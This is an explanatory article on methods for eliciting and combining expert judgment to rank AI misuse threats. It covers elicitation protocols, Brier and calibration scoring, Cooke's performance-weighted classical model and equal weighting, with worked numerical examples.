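# How to Elicit and Combine Expert Judgment When Ranking AI Misuse Threats

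## What experts are asked when AI misuse threats are ranked

AI misuse is harm that people cause on purpose using artificial intelligence. The usual examples are cyberattacks, biological weapons, fraud and disinformation. The term excludes accidents and damage from AI systems pursuing goals of their own. Ranking misuse threats means ordering them by how much attention each deserves. The ranking of the most serious threats relies largely on expert elicitation, a set procedure for getting judgments, usually probabilities, from people who know the subject. Aggregation then combines the separate judgments into one estimate or ranking.

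Governments and companies need to rank AI misuse threats because they cannot defend against all of them at once. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 AI experts, cites guidance from the US standards institute NIST that organisations must triage because resources are finite. It also cites the advice in ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood.

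For common harms, a statistician can estimate both quantities from records, but no such records exist for the worst misuse threats. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains why the substitutes are poor. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, indicate whether a capability exists but not how likely anyone is to do damage with it. Incident databases often record an attack without recording what part AI played. And the catastrophes that most worry planners have not happened. Nuclear safety and volcanology have long been in a similar position, and *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* describes expert judgment as a cornerstone of risk analysis for more than fifty years. But Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, advise using it only where other data are insufficient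 and there is little chance of getting more. Jackson and colleagues also observe that experts with no data at all struggle to give informed answers.

### The steps of an exercise

If a ministry wants to rank ten misuse threats, someone first has to write the list, and how they divide it affects the ranking. If the organisers split fraud into four kinds and leave cyberattacks whole, each kind of fraud will probably rank lower than fraud as a whole would have. Overlapping categories also cause problems. Saeri and colleagues used 24 categories, including both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities", and acknowledge that an AI system helping someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both.

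The next step is to define the threat, because experts cannot put a probability on a topic like "AI-enabled cyberattack". A usable version might read: "Between January 2027 and December 2031, attackers who used an AI model to plan or carry out a cyberattack cause direct losses above $10 billion in a single incident." The wording should also settle whether the ministry means all the harm from such attacks or only the part that AI adds, and what defences the experts should assume. Even a small ambiguity can distort the estimates. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had panels of AI models estimate the same ransomware quantities as a human panel and found a systematic gap between the two. They traced it to an ambiguity in the conditions attached to one quantity, and when they restated the question, the estimates became consistent.

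The organisers then choose the experts. Hanea and colleagues report that an equally weighted average becomes fairly stable with between five and twelve people; with fewer than five, one outlier can swing it, and beyond twelve, each extra person adds little. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) adds that experts need not only to know the subject but also to be able to adapt that knowledge to new circumstances and express it in numbers. For AI misuse, a further difficulty is that few people know both the field of harm (virology, say) and what AI models can do.

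The experts read a file of evidence and answer alone. Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, written for people who run trials in rare diseases, recommend four questions for each quantity:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you, between 50% and 100%, that the truth lies in your range?

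All four answers have a clear meaning for a quantity such as next year's fraud losses. For a one-off catastrophe, it is hard to say what a range of "1% to 4%" around the event's probability would refer to. Hanea and colleagues would still ask for the range, on the untested but sensible assumption that it makes people think harder, but would use only the best estimate in the calculation.

The methods differ in what happens after the experts answer privately. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons and may revise their own over several rounds. In the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), experts make a private estimate, hold one facilitated discussion, and then make a second private estimate. Under SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, the group tries to agree on a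 single answer. In the classical model, experts don't share their answers, which are weighted by each expert's measured accuracy. An analyst then combines the final answers and ranks the threats.

Hanea and colleagues want organisers to separate questions of fact from questions of value as cleanly as they can. How many people an attack would kill is a question of fact, even if the answer is uncertain, but whether those deaths are worse than the collapse of a democracy is a question of value, on which a virologist has no special authority. Any ranking that covers both kinds of harm still has to weigh them against each other, often in the detailed wording of a severity scale.

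### Rank, probability and expected loss

Analysts can ask experts to rank or score the threats directly, to estimate the probability of a defined harm within a set period, or to estimate the expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. They often calculate expected loss from separate components. Jackson and colleagues describe one approach that estimates expected damage per year by combining how often attackers try, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much harm a successful attempt does.

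Two invented threats show how much the choice can affect the ranking. In the first, criminals clone voices to defraud pensioners, succeeding 20,000 times a year and taking $5,000 each time. In the second, a group uses AI to help build and release an engineered pathogen, which has a 1 in 500 chance of happening each year and would cause $500 billion in losses.

| What the experts estimate | Voice-clone fraud | Engineered pathogen | Ranked first |
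|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of any loss within five years | almost 100% | about 1% | Fraud |
| Chance of a single loss above $100 billion within five years | almost 0% | about 1% | Pathogen |
| Expected loss per year | $100 million | $1 billion | Pathogen |
| Expected loss per year, if the pathogen's chance is 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | $50 million | Fraud |

The fraud does not change between the last two rows. The order flips once the pathogen's yearly chance drops below 1 in 5,000. Experts can disagree about whether that chance is 1 in 500 or 1 in 10,000, and no record can show who is right. Expected loss also treats a 1 in 500 chance of losing $500 billion as equal to a certain loss of $1 billion, which a government might reasonably refuse to do.

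Direct scores avoid the arithmetic, but they can mislead. If the organisers ask only how "serious" each threat is, one expert will think about how often it happens and another about how bad it would be, and the average of their scores measures neither. Written definitions for each mark help, but averages can still mislead if the marks are unevenly spaced. On the five-point severity scale in the survey by Saeri and colleagues, "substantial" financial harm (3) ends at $100 million and "catastrophic" harm (5) starts above $100 billion. A threat certain to do substantial harm averages 3, as does one with an even chance of being negligible (1) or catastrophic, but the second threat's expected loss is at least 500 times larger.

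### Measuring how good an expert's answers are

There are several ways to score an expert's answers once the truth is known. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If an expert gives a 10% probability to each of fifty events, about five should occur; if fifteen do, the expert's probabilities were too low. Calibration also applies to ranges. Hemming and colleagues explain that ranges an expert holds with 80% confidence should contain the truth eight times in ten, and an expert whose ranges contain it only four times in ten is overconfident.

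Good calibration is not enough to rank threats. Someone who gave every threat on the list a 2% probability might be perfectly calibrated across the list, but their estimates would not put the threats in any order.

A narrower range is more informative. Suppose a country's hospitals suffer 120 ransomware attacks next year. One expert had predicted 100 to 150 and another 10 to 1,000. Both ranges include the true number, but the narrower one is far more useful to a planner. A third expert's range of 125 to 130 was more informative than either, but it missed the true number. Experts can usually improve their calibration by widening their ranges, so organisers need to look at both calibration and informativeness.

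The Brier score measures how accurate an expert's probability estimates are. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. An expert who gave 80% to an event that happened and 30% to one that did not gets 0.04 and 0.09, an average of 0.065. Saying 50% both times would have scored 0.25. The meteorologist Glenn Brier devised the measure for weather forecasts. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) counts the errors on "rain" and "no rain" separately, so its scale runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. In the paper's example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.42 on that scale, while the actual forecasts, which distinguished wet occasions from dry ones,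 scored 0.19.

The score rewards honest estimates. If the true chance of an event is q and the expert states p, the average score over many such events is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The expert cannot change q(1 − q), so she does best by stating p = q.

The Brier score is less reliable for comparing forecasters on rare events. *Accurate Prediction of Electoral Outcomes* (2017) describes an event with a true chance of 1 in 10, where one forecaster always says 0 and another always says 25%. By the formula above they average 0.10 and 0.1125, so the forecaster who called the event impossible gets the better score. Someone who believes the chance is 10% still does best by saying 10%, so *The problem with the Brier score* goes too far when it concludes from a similar example that the measure will push forecasters towards zero. The weakness appears when organisers compare two people who are both wrong.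 A ten-point error adds the same expected penalty whether it turns 60% into 50% or 10% into 0, but for a catastrophe the second mistake is much worse. A logarithmic score avoids this because it gives an unlimited penalty when an event that a forecaster called impossible happens.

*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) points out that with few cases, even perfect probabilities can score badly by chance. If ten independent events each have a true chance of 5%, there is a 60% chance that none happens. In that case, an expert who said 0% for every event scores better than one who gave the correct 5%.

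### Three kinds of average

The analyst then has to combine the experts' answers, and the choice of average matters when the probabilities are small. Suppose five experts put the chance of the pathogen attack within five years at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 1% and 20%.

The arithmetic mean adds the five figures and divides by five, giving 4.2%. Almost all of that comes from the one expert who said 20%. The median is the middle figure when the answers are sorted, here 0.1%, and it would be the same if the highest answer were 90%. The geometric mean multiplies the five probabilities together and takes the fifth root (with n experts, the nth root), which gives 0.29%. Raising one answer tenfold shifts it by the same factor as lowering that answer tenfold, and a single answer of zero makes the result zero.

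So the same five people's answers yield estimates that differ by a factor of about forty depending on how they are combined, enough to move a threat a long way up or down a list. Lorenz and Fritz use the mean for ordinary quantities and the median where a few answers are very high. When experts have given ranges, Jiang and colleagues suggest either averaging the low, best and high values separately, or turning each expert's answers into a full probability distribution and pooling the distributions. The second method may perform better but takes more work.

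### What "reliable" can mean

People who call a ranking reliable may mean that the same panel would produce it again, that a different panel would produce it too, or that it matches what happens.

Repeating an exercise is the easiest of these to arrange, but for a long time few people did it. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001) wrote in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* that nobody had assessed the validity or reproducibility of most earlier risk rankings. In a companion study that came close to a repeat test, *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001) had 218 risk managers rank the health and safety risks at an imaginary school, both directly and through a procedure based on the separate attributes of each risk. The two rankings agreed reasonably well, for individuals and for groups. This is encouraging evidence that people rank risks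 consistently, but dangers at a school are far more familiar than an AI-assisted pandemic.

Agreement between panels is harder to get. *Research priorities for child and adolescent physical activity and sedentary behaviours* reports on two panels, 24 experts in all, who separately set priorities for the same field of research. Eleven items appeared in both panels' top twenty. Each panel had drawn up its own list of candidates, so some of the disagreement may have arisen before the rating began. Giving both panels a fixed list of threats would hide that source of disagreement without removing it. Rankings may also be more consistent than numerical estimates. Jackson and colleagues note that two risk models can produce very different estimates of expected annual damage and still identify the same countermeasure as the most valuable. They count such agreement as a good sign, but it is a weaker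 one when both panels have read the same reports, because they can share a mistake.

A decision-maker most wants to know whether a ranking matches events. A few years of loss figures would settle this for voice-clone fraud, but not for the pathogen. If one expert puts the chance of an attack over five years at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%, then five years without an attack had a 99% chance of occurring if the first is right and a 99.9% chance if the second is, so the ministry gains almost no evidence about whom to believe. Spending on defence makes the record even harder to interpret, since an attack that never comes may have been unlikely all along or may have been prevented.

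Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, see the difficulty of checking experts' estimates as built into the method, because organisers turn to experts when they lack the data needed to check them. Jiang and colleagues can eventually compare their experts' estimates with the results of a clinical trial. Researchers on catastrophic misuse must rely on indirect tests, such as whether estimates change in the right direction when new evidence arrives, and whether the people or methods behind them do well on similar questions with known answers.

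## Weighting experts by their measured accuracy

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, thinks organisers should test experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to the judgments of those who do well. He and his colleagues Max Mendel and Wim Thijs proposed a method for doing this, called the classical model, in 1988. Analysts have since used it to estimate the risks of nuclear accidents, volcanic eruptions, contaminated food and melting ice sheets.

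### Why test the experts

Experts' accuracy varies widely when someone checks their answers. Colson and Cooke's 2018 review covered 320 experts from 33 studies. Most of the studies used ten calibration questions, which are questions from the experts' field whose answers the organisers know or soon will. Each expert got a calibration score between 0 and 1. A score below 0.05 means that if the expert's stated probabilities were right, results this bad would occur less than one time in twenty. Of the 320 experts, 233 scored below 0.05 and about a third scored below 0.0001.

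The gap can be just as wide within a single panel. Nine specialists estimated the damage that invasive species do to the Great Lakes, and their scores ranged from 0.45 to about one in a billion. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) reports that across 49 studies, the best and worst scores on the same panel generally differed by a factor of ten thousand or more. An expert who knows a great deal about lake ecology can still score low by giving ranges that are far too narrow.

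Organisers probably could not have identified the good scorers from their CVs. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels whose members rated one another's expertise. The ratings matched years of experience and number of publications, but not accuracy. Weighting experts by how often other scientists cite them can also produce badly calibrated estimates.

Cooke also argues for measuring experts' accuracy on grounds of accountability. If a ministry averages the estimates of ten untested virologists, it can defend the result only by pointing to their credentials. If it also asked them calibration questions, it could at least compare some of their answers with the facts. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reports that the US Defense Intelligence Agency adopted experts' numerical probabilities in 1976 and dropped them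 a few years later because nobody had validated them.

The experts also accept the scoring rules before they see the results, so they can support the combined estimate even if they disagree on the answer. Cooke calls this rational consensus. Hanea and Nane (2021) point out in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* that this approach assumes people who do well on the calibration questions will also do well on the target questions, which are the ones the exercise is meant to answer.

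### The calibration score

In the classical model, an expert usually answers each question with three numbers, called quantiles. She thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below the lowest number, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest. Suppose the question is how many ransomware attacks hospitals will report next quarter, and she answers 20, 35 and 80. These numbers create four bins: up to 20, from 20 to 35, from 35 to 80, and above 80. If her probabilities are right, the true values over many questions should fall into the four bins in the proportions p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

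The analyst counts where the true values of the N calibration questions actually fell, which gives the observed shares s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄). Relative entropy measures how far these are from the expected shares:

I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

It is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. An empty bin adds nothing to the sum.

Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, gives the next step. If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent of one another, the quantity 2N·I(s, p) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, a standard curve in statistics. (There are three degrees of freedom because any three of the shares determine the fourth.) The calibration score is the probability that a variable with this distribution comes out at least as high as the expert's own result:

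C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N·I(s, p))

In this example, three experts each answer ten questions. For expert A, one true value fell below her range, four in the lower middle bin, four in the upper middle bin and one above her range. Her relative entropy is 2 × 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45), which is 0.1386 − 0.0942 = 0.0444. Multiplying by 2N = 20 gives about 0.89, and a chi-squared variable exceeds 0.89 83% of the time.

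| Expert | True values in each bin | 2N·I(s, p) | Calibration score | Weight, if all three are equally informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 68% |
| B | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 2.98 | 0.39 | 32% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 | 0.1% |

Expert C's ranges missed the true value six times in ten, when they should have missed about once. He gets roughly 1/460 of Expert A's weight, so on a panel of just those two, A would have 99.8% of the influence.

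That seems a reasonable way to treat C, but the gap between A and B is harder to justify. Hanea and Nane constructed a case with exactly these counts, in which the two experts gave the same answers except for four middle values, which B got exactly right. A true value equal to the expert's middle value counts towards the lower bin, so B's counts became lopsided and his score fell by half. Although B was more accurate, he would get less than half of A's weight. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into the difference between two scores when both are above about 0.05, but the weights still depend on it.

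Ten questions also cap the score at 0.83, which A achieved, because a perfect 1 would require half a true value in a bin. Reaching 1 takes at least 20 questions. An expert whose ranges contained all ten true values, five on each side of the middle number, would score only 0.55, because ranges that never miss look slightly too wide. The chi-squared curve is also a rough fit with so few questions. When Hanea and Nane simulated perfectly calibrated experts, the results matched the curve well with a hundred questions but looked quite unlike it with ten.

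### From scores to weights

Because wide ranges can earn a good calibration score, the classical model also scores how informative they are. The analyst takes the lowest and highest values that anyone on the panel gave, stretches the interval to include the true value if it is known, and usually adds 10% at each end. If bin k takes up a share rₖ of that interval, the expert's information score for the question is:

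Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)

The score is zero for an expert who spreads her probability evenly over the whole interval, and it rises as she concentrates it. For a percentage that could lie from 0 to 100, answers of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55. Answers of 40, 50 and 60 score about 1.1, so halving the range roughly doubles the score. The analyst averages the scores over all the calibration questions.

An expert's combined score is her calibration score multiplied by her information score. Calibration dominates the product because, within a study, information scores typically differ by a factor of about three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude. If C's ranges had been three times as informative as those of A and B, his weight would have risen only from 0.1% to 0.4%.

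Then comes a cut-off, usually written α. Experts with calibration scores below α get no weight, and the rest get weight in proportion to their combined scores:

w = C × information, if C ≥ α; otherwise w = 0

Like the Brier score, the combined score makes honesty the best policy, but only if there is a cut-off and only over large sets of questions. Cooke notes that the mathematics does not determine where the cut-off should be, so the analyst tries each possibility. In the example, the analyst could keep all three experts, drop C, or keep only A. The analyst pools the remaining experts' answers for each option, scores each pool on the calibration questions as if it were another expert, and chooses the cut-off whose pool has the highest combined score.

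Weighting experts by their measured accuracy often leaves very few of them with any weight. In 15 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, a single expert got all of it. They say this usually happens because adding anyone else would only dilute the best expert's answers. On the Great Lakes panel, two of the nine experts shared all the weight. The weighted and unweighted combinations of the panel's answers gave similar middle estimates, but the unweighted ranges were 34% wider on average. Experts without weight still affect the result a little, because their answers help to set the interval. Even so, a ministry might struggle to defend a ranking of threats that rests on one person's numbers.

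A variant of the method recalculates the weights for every question, using each expert's information score on that question alone. A virologist who gives a wide range on a malware question then has less influence on it than on a question about viruses.

To pool the answers, the analyst turns each expert's quantiles into a full probability distribution by spreading the probability evenly between neighboring quantiles, then takes the weighted average of the distributions. If an expert with 70% of the weight puts the chance of losses above $1 billion at 10%, and another with the remaining 30% puts it at 40%, the pooled chance is 19%.

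This approach works for quantities such as money lost or people killed, but does not suit yes-or-no questions such as "will there be an AI-assisted pathogen attack within five years?" Cooke proposed a version for such events, but Hanea and Nane report that it needs many more calibration questions and that few people have used it. Organisers could instead ask for a quantity, such as the number of deaths if an attack took place. Very small percentages are also a problem, because experts often give 0% as their lowest quantile, which implies a one in twenty chance that the true percentage is negative.

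### How well performance weighting has worked

In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) compared performance weighting with equal weighting in the same 33 studies, all done professionally for clients such as governments and health bodies. On the questions used to set the weights, performance weighting had the higher combined score in every study except a four-person panel on child health insurance in Nebraska. The score for performance weighting was typically 3.4 times the score for equal weighting.

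That is a weak test, because the weights were fitted to the same questions. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* adds that such comparisons measure performance with the same combined score that produces the weights, which may automatically favour Cooke's method.

 The better test is to set the weights on some of the questions and score the result on the others, which statisticians call cross-validation.

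Colson and Cooke used 80% of each study's questions to set the weights. With ten questions, there are 45 ways to choose eight. For each, they calculated the weights from the eight, scored both kinds of pool on the remaining two, and averaged the scores over all 45. Performance weighting scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would happen about one time in a thousand. But the typical advantage shrank from a factor of 3.4 to 1.4.

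All of that advantage came from narrower ranges. On the held-back questions, the performance-weighted pools were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration scores were only about three quarters as high. The lower calibration may matter little, since both averages were near 0.5, the expected average for a perfectly calibrated expert. But two or three questions are too few to measure calibration well, and planners worried about catastrophes have more reason than most to avoid ranges that are too narrow.

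Two of the 33 studies dealt with subjects close to AI misuse. In a study of terrorism with seven experts, the expert with the best combined score had a calibration score of only 0.02. The performance-weighted pool had a calibration score of 0.39 on the questions used to set the weights, and its combined score on the held-back questions was 1.3 times that of equal weighting. In a study of how people respond to different doses of bioterror agents, its combined score on the held-back questions was twice that of equal weighting. But that study concerned biology, and ranking threats also requires estimates of what attackers will do.

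Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts. Performance weighting was ahead in 42 of them, typically by a factor of 1.6. It helped most when the panel included a very well-calibrated expert. The typical advantage was a factor of 2.1 when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, and 1.2 otherwise. Critics who split the questions in other ways have found weaker results.

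These tests support the method more than they support the weights in any one study. Cooke and colleagues illustrate this with a 2018 panel on ice sheets, which had 20 experts and 16 calibration questions. Weights were calculated for each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight under at least one set, and for seven of them it ranged from zero to the entire weight, depending on which three questions were left out.

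Cooke and colleagues tested whether the high scorers were just lucky by shuffling the answers within each panel. An artificial expert might get one real expert's answer to question 1, another's answer to question 2, and so on. They made 1,000 shuffled panels for every study. If luck explained the differences between experts, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of its shuffled versions, whereas luck would produce two or three such cases. They estimate that luck might still be the explanation in about a fifth of the studies.

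Experts can differ consistently in accuracy even when ten questions are too few to work out how much weight each deserves, so the result does not support the conclusion that equal weighting must be inferior.

### How much of the gain comes from the weights

The same paper compares ways of producing a single best estimate. In one exercise at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533. When the analysts pooled the experts' full distributions and took the median, they got close to 200, whether they weighted the experts by performance or equally.

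Across 570 predictions, averaging the experts' median estimates typically produced errors 65% larger than performance-weighted pooling and 46% larger than equally weighted pooling. Cooke and colleagues also describe these figures as 65% and 46% reductions in error, which overstates the improvement. Switching from averaging to pooling reduces the error by 39% with performance weights (1 − 1/1.65) and by 32% with equal weights (1 − 1/1.46).

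Changing only the weights, from performance-based to equal, made errors about 13% larger (1.65 / 1.46 ≈ 1.13). So most of the improvement came from asking for ranges and pooling whole distributions, which organisers can do without writing calibration questions.

Averaging experts' quantiles can also make a panel look far too confident. Suppose one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives a range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as each original range but very unlikely according to both experts. Pooling the distributions instead gives weight to both original ranges.

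### What makes a good calibration question

The weights are only as good as the calibration questions used to set them. Quigley, Colson and colleagues (2018), in *Elicitation in the Classical Model*, describe these as questions from the experts' own field, and there is evidence that the field matters. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) recounts an experiment that Cooke and Louis Goossens ran with teachers and students at a technical training institution. The teachers were better calibrated and more informative than the students on technical questions. Colson and Cooke report that experts do no better than anyone else on general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, and that their scores on these questions do not predict how well they will do in their own field.

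The experts should not know the answer to a test question or be able to look it up, but they should be able to reason towards it. Good sources include unpublished data, new breakdowns of existing data, and reports that will appear soon after the exercise. Hanea and Nane give the example of asking experts in November about vaccination rates that the World Health Organization will publish in December. They prefer questions about the future in exactly the right field. Questions about the past, or about a neighbouring field, are reasonable substitutes, but questions about the past in a neighbouring field are a last resort.

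Sometimes organisers can test experts only on questions from a neighbouring field. Researchers who wanted to know how a parasite would affect a species of oyster had no data on that pairing, so they asked experts about the same parasite in another oyster species and a related parasite in the same oyster. This problem is harder for organisers studying AI catastrophes.

Hanea and Nane also want calibration questions to have the same format as the target questions. They cite studies in which experts who were good at giving quantiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another. If the exercise covers several disciplines, each needs its share of questions or its own panel, so a panel of virologists and AI researchers would need questions about both subjects. The background file must not contain the answers. Organisers should ask one or two specialists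 to help write and try out the questions, but those specialists can't then serve on the panel, which is a drawback in a field with few experts.

The questions should also be independent, which organisers often overlook. Suppose five of the ten questions are about ransomware in five countries. If a new criminal group causes a worldwide surge, all five true values may be above everyone's ranges. Even a perfectly calibrated expert would then seem to have made five separate mistakes, although a single unexpected event caused them all.

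In simulations with related questions, *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) found that up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05, when only 5% should have. Calleo also re-examined three real studies, one on political violence, one on terrorism and conflict, and one on oil markets and economic growth. Each had 18 to 21 questions, which carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. The results for individual experts depended on how he modelled the connections between questions.

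The effect on the weights can be large. If the ten questions in the earlier example carried only as much information as six independent ones, C's calibration score would rise from 0.002 to 0.03, and A's advantage over him would fall from about 460:1 to about 31:1. Writing more questions of the same kind helps only up to a point. Under Calleo's model, if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, the whole set carries no more information than about 15 independent questions, however many it contains.

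### How many questions, and what they cost

Cooke originally recommended eight to ten calibration questions. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for an exercise with up to 35 target questions and a workshop of a day or more. They say this recommendation comes from experience, since nobody has properly studied expert fatigue.

In 2014, Justin Eggstaff, Thomas Mazzuchi and Shahram Sarkani studied how the number of questions affects performance weighting. They divided the questions in each of 62 studies in every possible way between setting the weights and testing them, which gives 1,022 divisions for a study with ten questions. According to Colson and Cooke, performance weighting did better overall in 45 of the 62 studies, and its middle estimate was closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million predictions. It did better most often when five fewer questions were used to set the weights than to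 test them. Its advantage shrank when a very large number were used to set the weights, but few studies had enough questions to test this well.

In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the typical advantage of performance weighting grew with the share of questions used to set the weights, from a factor of 1.2 with a tenth of the questions to 1.3 with half and 1.5 with nine tenths. The weights were also very unstable until about 70% of the questions were used, or seven in a typical study with ten. But studies with more calibration questions did not show a larger advantage than studies with fewer. The evidence therefore gives organisers good reason not to rely on three or four questions, and much less guidance on whether to use ten or twenty.

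Calibration questions take up the experts' time. On the Great Lakes panel, every expert answered 13 calibration questions and 41 target questions. Each question required three numbers, so each expert gave 162 numbers, about a quarter of them only for scoring. The share would be higher in a small exercise. If a ministry asked one target question about each of ten threats and followed the advice to use 15 calibration questions, its experts would spend more time on the calibration questions than on the threats.

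The organisers also have more to do. *How to conduct a classical model study* (Colson, 2016) lists 13 steps, including a pilot, training for the experts and feedback on their scores. Cooke's original design called for a separate face-to-face interview with each expert, though many organisers now hold workshops of between half a day and three days, or interview people online. For the 2018 ice sheet study, agreeing on the best calibration questions took longer than producing them. Cooke and colleagues think the hardest part is finding analysts who understand the statistics well enough to explain them to the experts and to the officials who commissioned the work. They write that an official who can't explain the method to a superior is unlikely to adopt it.

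## Giving every expert equal weight

Supporters of equal weighting agree that some experts are more accurate than others, but they doubt that a short test can identify the better ones reliably enough to improve on a simple average. Armstrong (2001), in *Combining Forecasts*, calls equal weights a reasonable starting point and recommends changing them only with good knowledge of the field or other relevant information.

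Equal weights also take little work and are easy to defend. The organisers don't have to write calibration questions, and the experts can spend all their time on the threats. A ministry that weights its advisers equally never has to explain why it ignored most of them. *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) adds that equal weighting works for any kind of answer, including probabilities for yes-or-no questions, which the classical model handles badly. It also reports that many people distrust equal weighting, partly because panel members who seem to know little get as much influence as everyone else.

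### Which errors cancel

Suppose ten experts estimate how much money criminals will steal next year with cloned voices. Some will guess too high and others too low, so many of their errors cancel when an analyst averages the answers. How much cancels depends on how alike the experts are. If each expert's error has variance σ² (a measure of its typical size) and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, the error of the average of n answers has variance:

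σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Adding experts shrinks (1 − ρ)/n towards zero but does nothing to ρ, which represents the errors that the experts share.

| Correlation between experts | Variance with nine experts | Variance with ten | Reduction from the tenth | Ten experts are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111σ² | 0.100σ² | 10% | 10 independent experts |
| 0.5 | 0.556σ² | 0.550σ² | 1% | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.822σ² | 0.820σ² | 0.3% | 1.2 |

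If the correlation between experts is 0.5, any number of them provides no more information than two independent experts. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows more generally that dependent sources carry only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

A tenth expert is far more useful if their errors are unrelated to those of the other nine. At the same correlation of 0.5 among the nine, adding this expert cuts the variance from 0.556σ² to 0.46σ², a 17% reduction instead of 1%. If a panel on engineered pathogens already has nine virologists who read the same reports, the organisers would probably gain more from adding someone who has studied attackers than another virologist, provided the newcomer is about as accurate.

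### How measured weights can backfire

Even the best possible weights are often only slightly better than equal weights. Suppose two experts make independent errors with variances of 1 and 2. The best weights are two thirds for the more accurate expert and one third for the other, which give the combined estimate a variance of 0.67. Equal weights give 0.75. If the organisers misjudge who is more accurate and reverse the weights, the variance rises to 1. In this example, they would have to identify the better expert more than three times in four for unequal weights to do better on average than equal ones.

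Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, calculated how often a calibration score ranks two experts in the wrong order. One imaginary expert was perfectly calibrated, while the other's 90% ranges contained the truth only 60% of the time. The overconfident expert scored higher 24% of the time with five questions and 14% of the time with ten. Even fifty questions were too few to distinguish a perfectly calibrated expert from one whose 90% ranges contained the truth 80% of the time.

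Cooke answers that the method only needs to detect large differences. Ten questions are enough to expose an expert who is severely overconfident and tends to err in the same direction. Real panels often include experts who score that badly, so the two-expert example above probably understates the benefit of good weights.

Correlated errors are a further problem for performance weighting. If two high scorers think alike, giving them most of the weight can leave the ministry with the equivalent of one adviser. *Modeling individual expertise in group judgments* (2013) considers it unclear, given bias and correlation, whether unequal weights improve on straight averaging.

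### What the critics tested

Robert Clemen, a decision analyst at Duke University, tested performance weighting on questions that played no part in setting the weights in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (Clemen, 2008). He took 14 studies, removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in nine of the 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable to performance weighting would happen about one time in five.

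In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) checked and confirmed half of Clemen's numbers but objected to the test's design, because removing a question raises the relative weight of experts who answered it badly, and the test then scores the panel on that same question.

He later illustrated the bias with a coin. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80% and the other at 20%. After five heads and five tails, both have done equally well, so they get equal weight and the panel's forecast is 50%. If an analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert seems four times as credible, and the panel's probability of tails drops to 32%. The analyst then tests the panel on the removed tail. If the analyst does this for each of the ten tosses in turn, the panel's combined probability for the actual results is about 87 times lower than under equal weights, although the two methods agree on the full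 data.

The example also partly supports the critics. If the analyst sets the weights from the nine remaining tosses and tests them on ten new ones, again with five heads and five tails, the weighted panel scores half as much as the equally weighted one. So most of the 87-fold penalty comes from the design of the test, but the unstable weights still lower the score.

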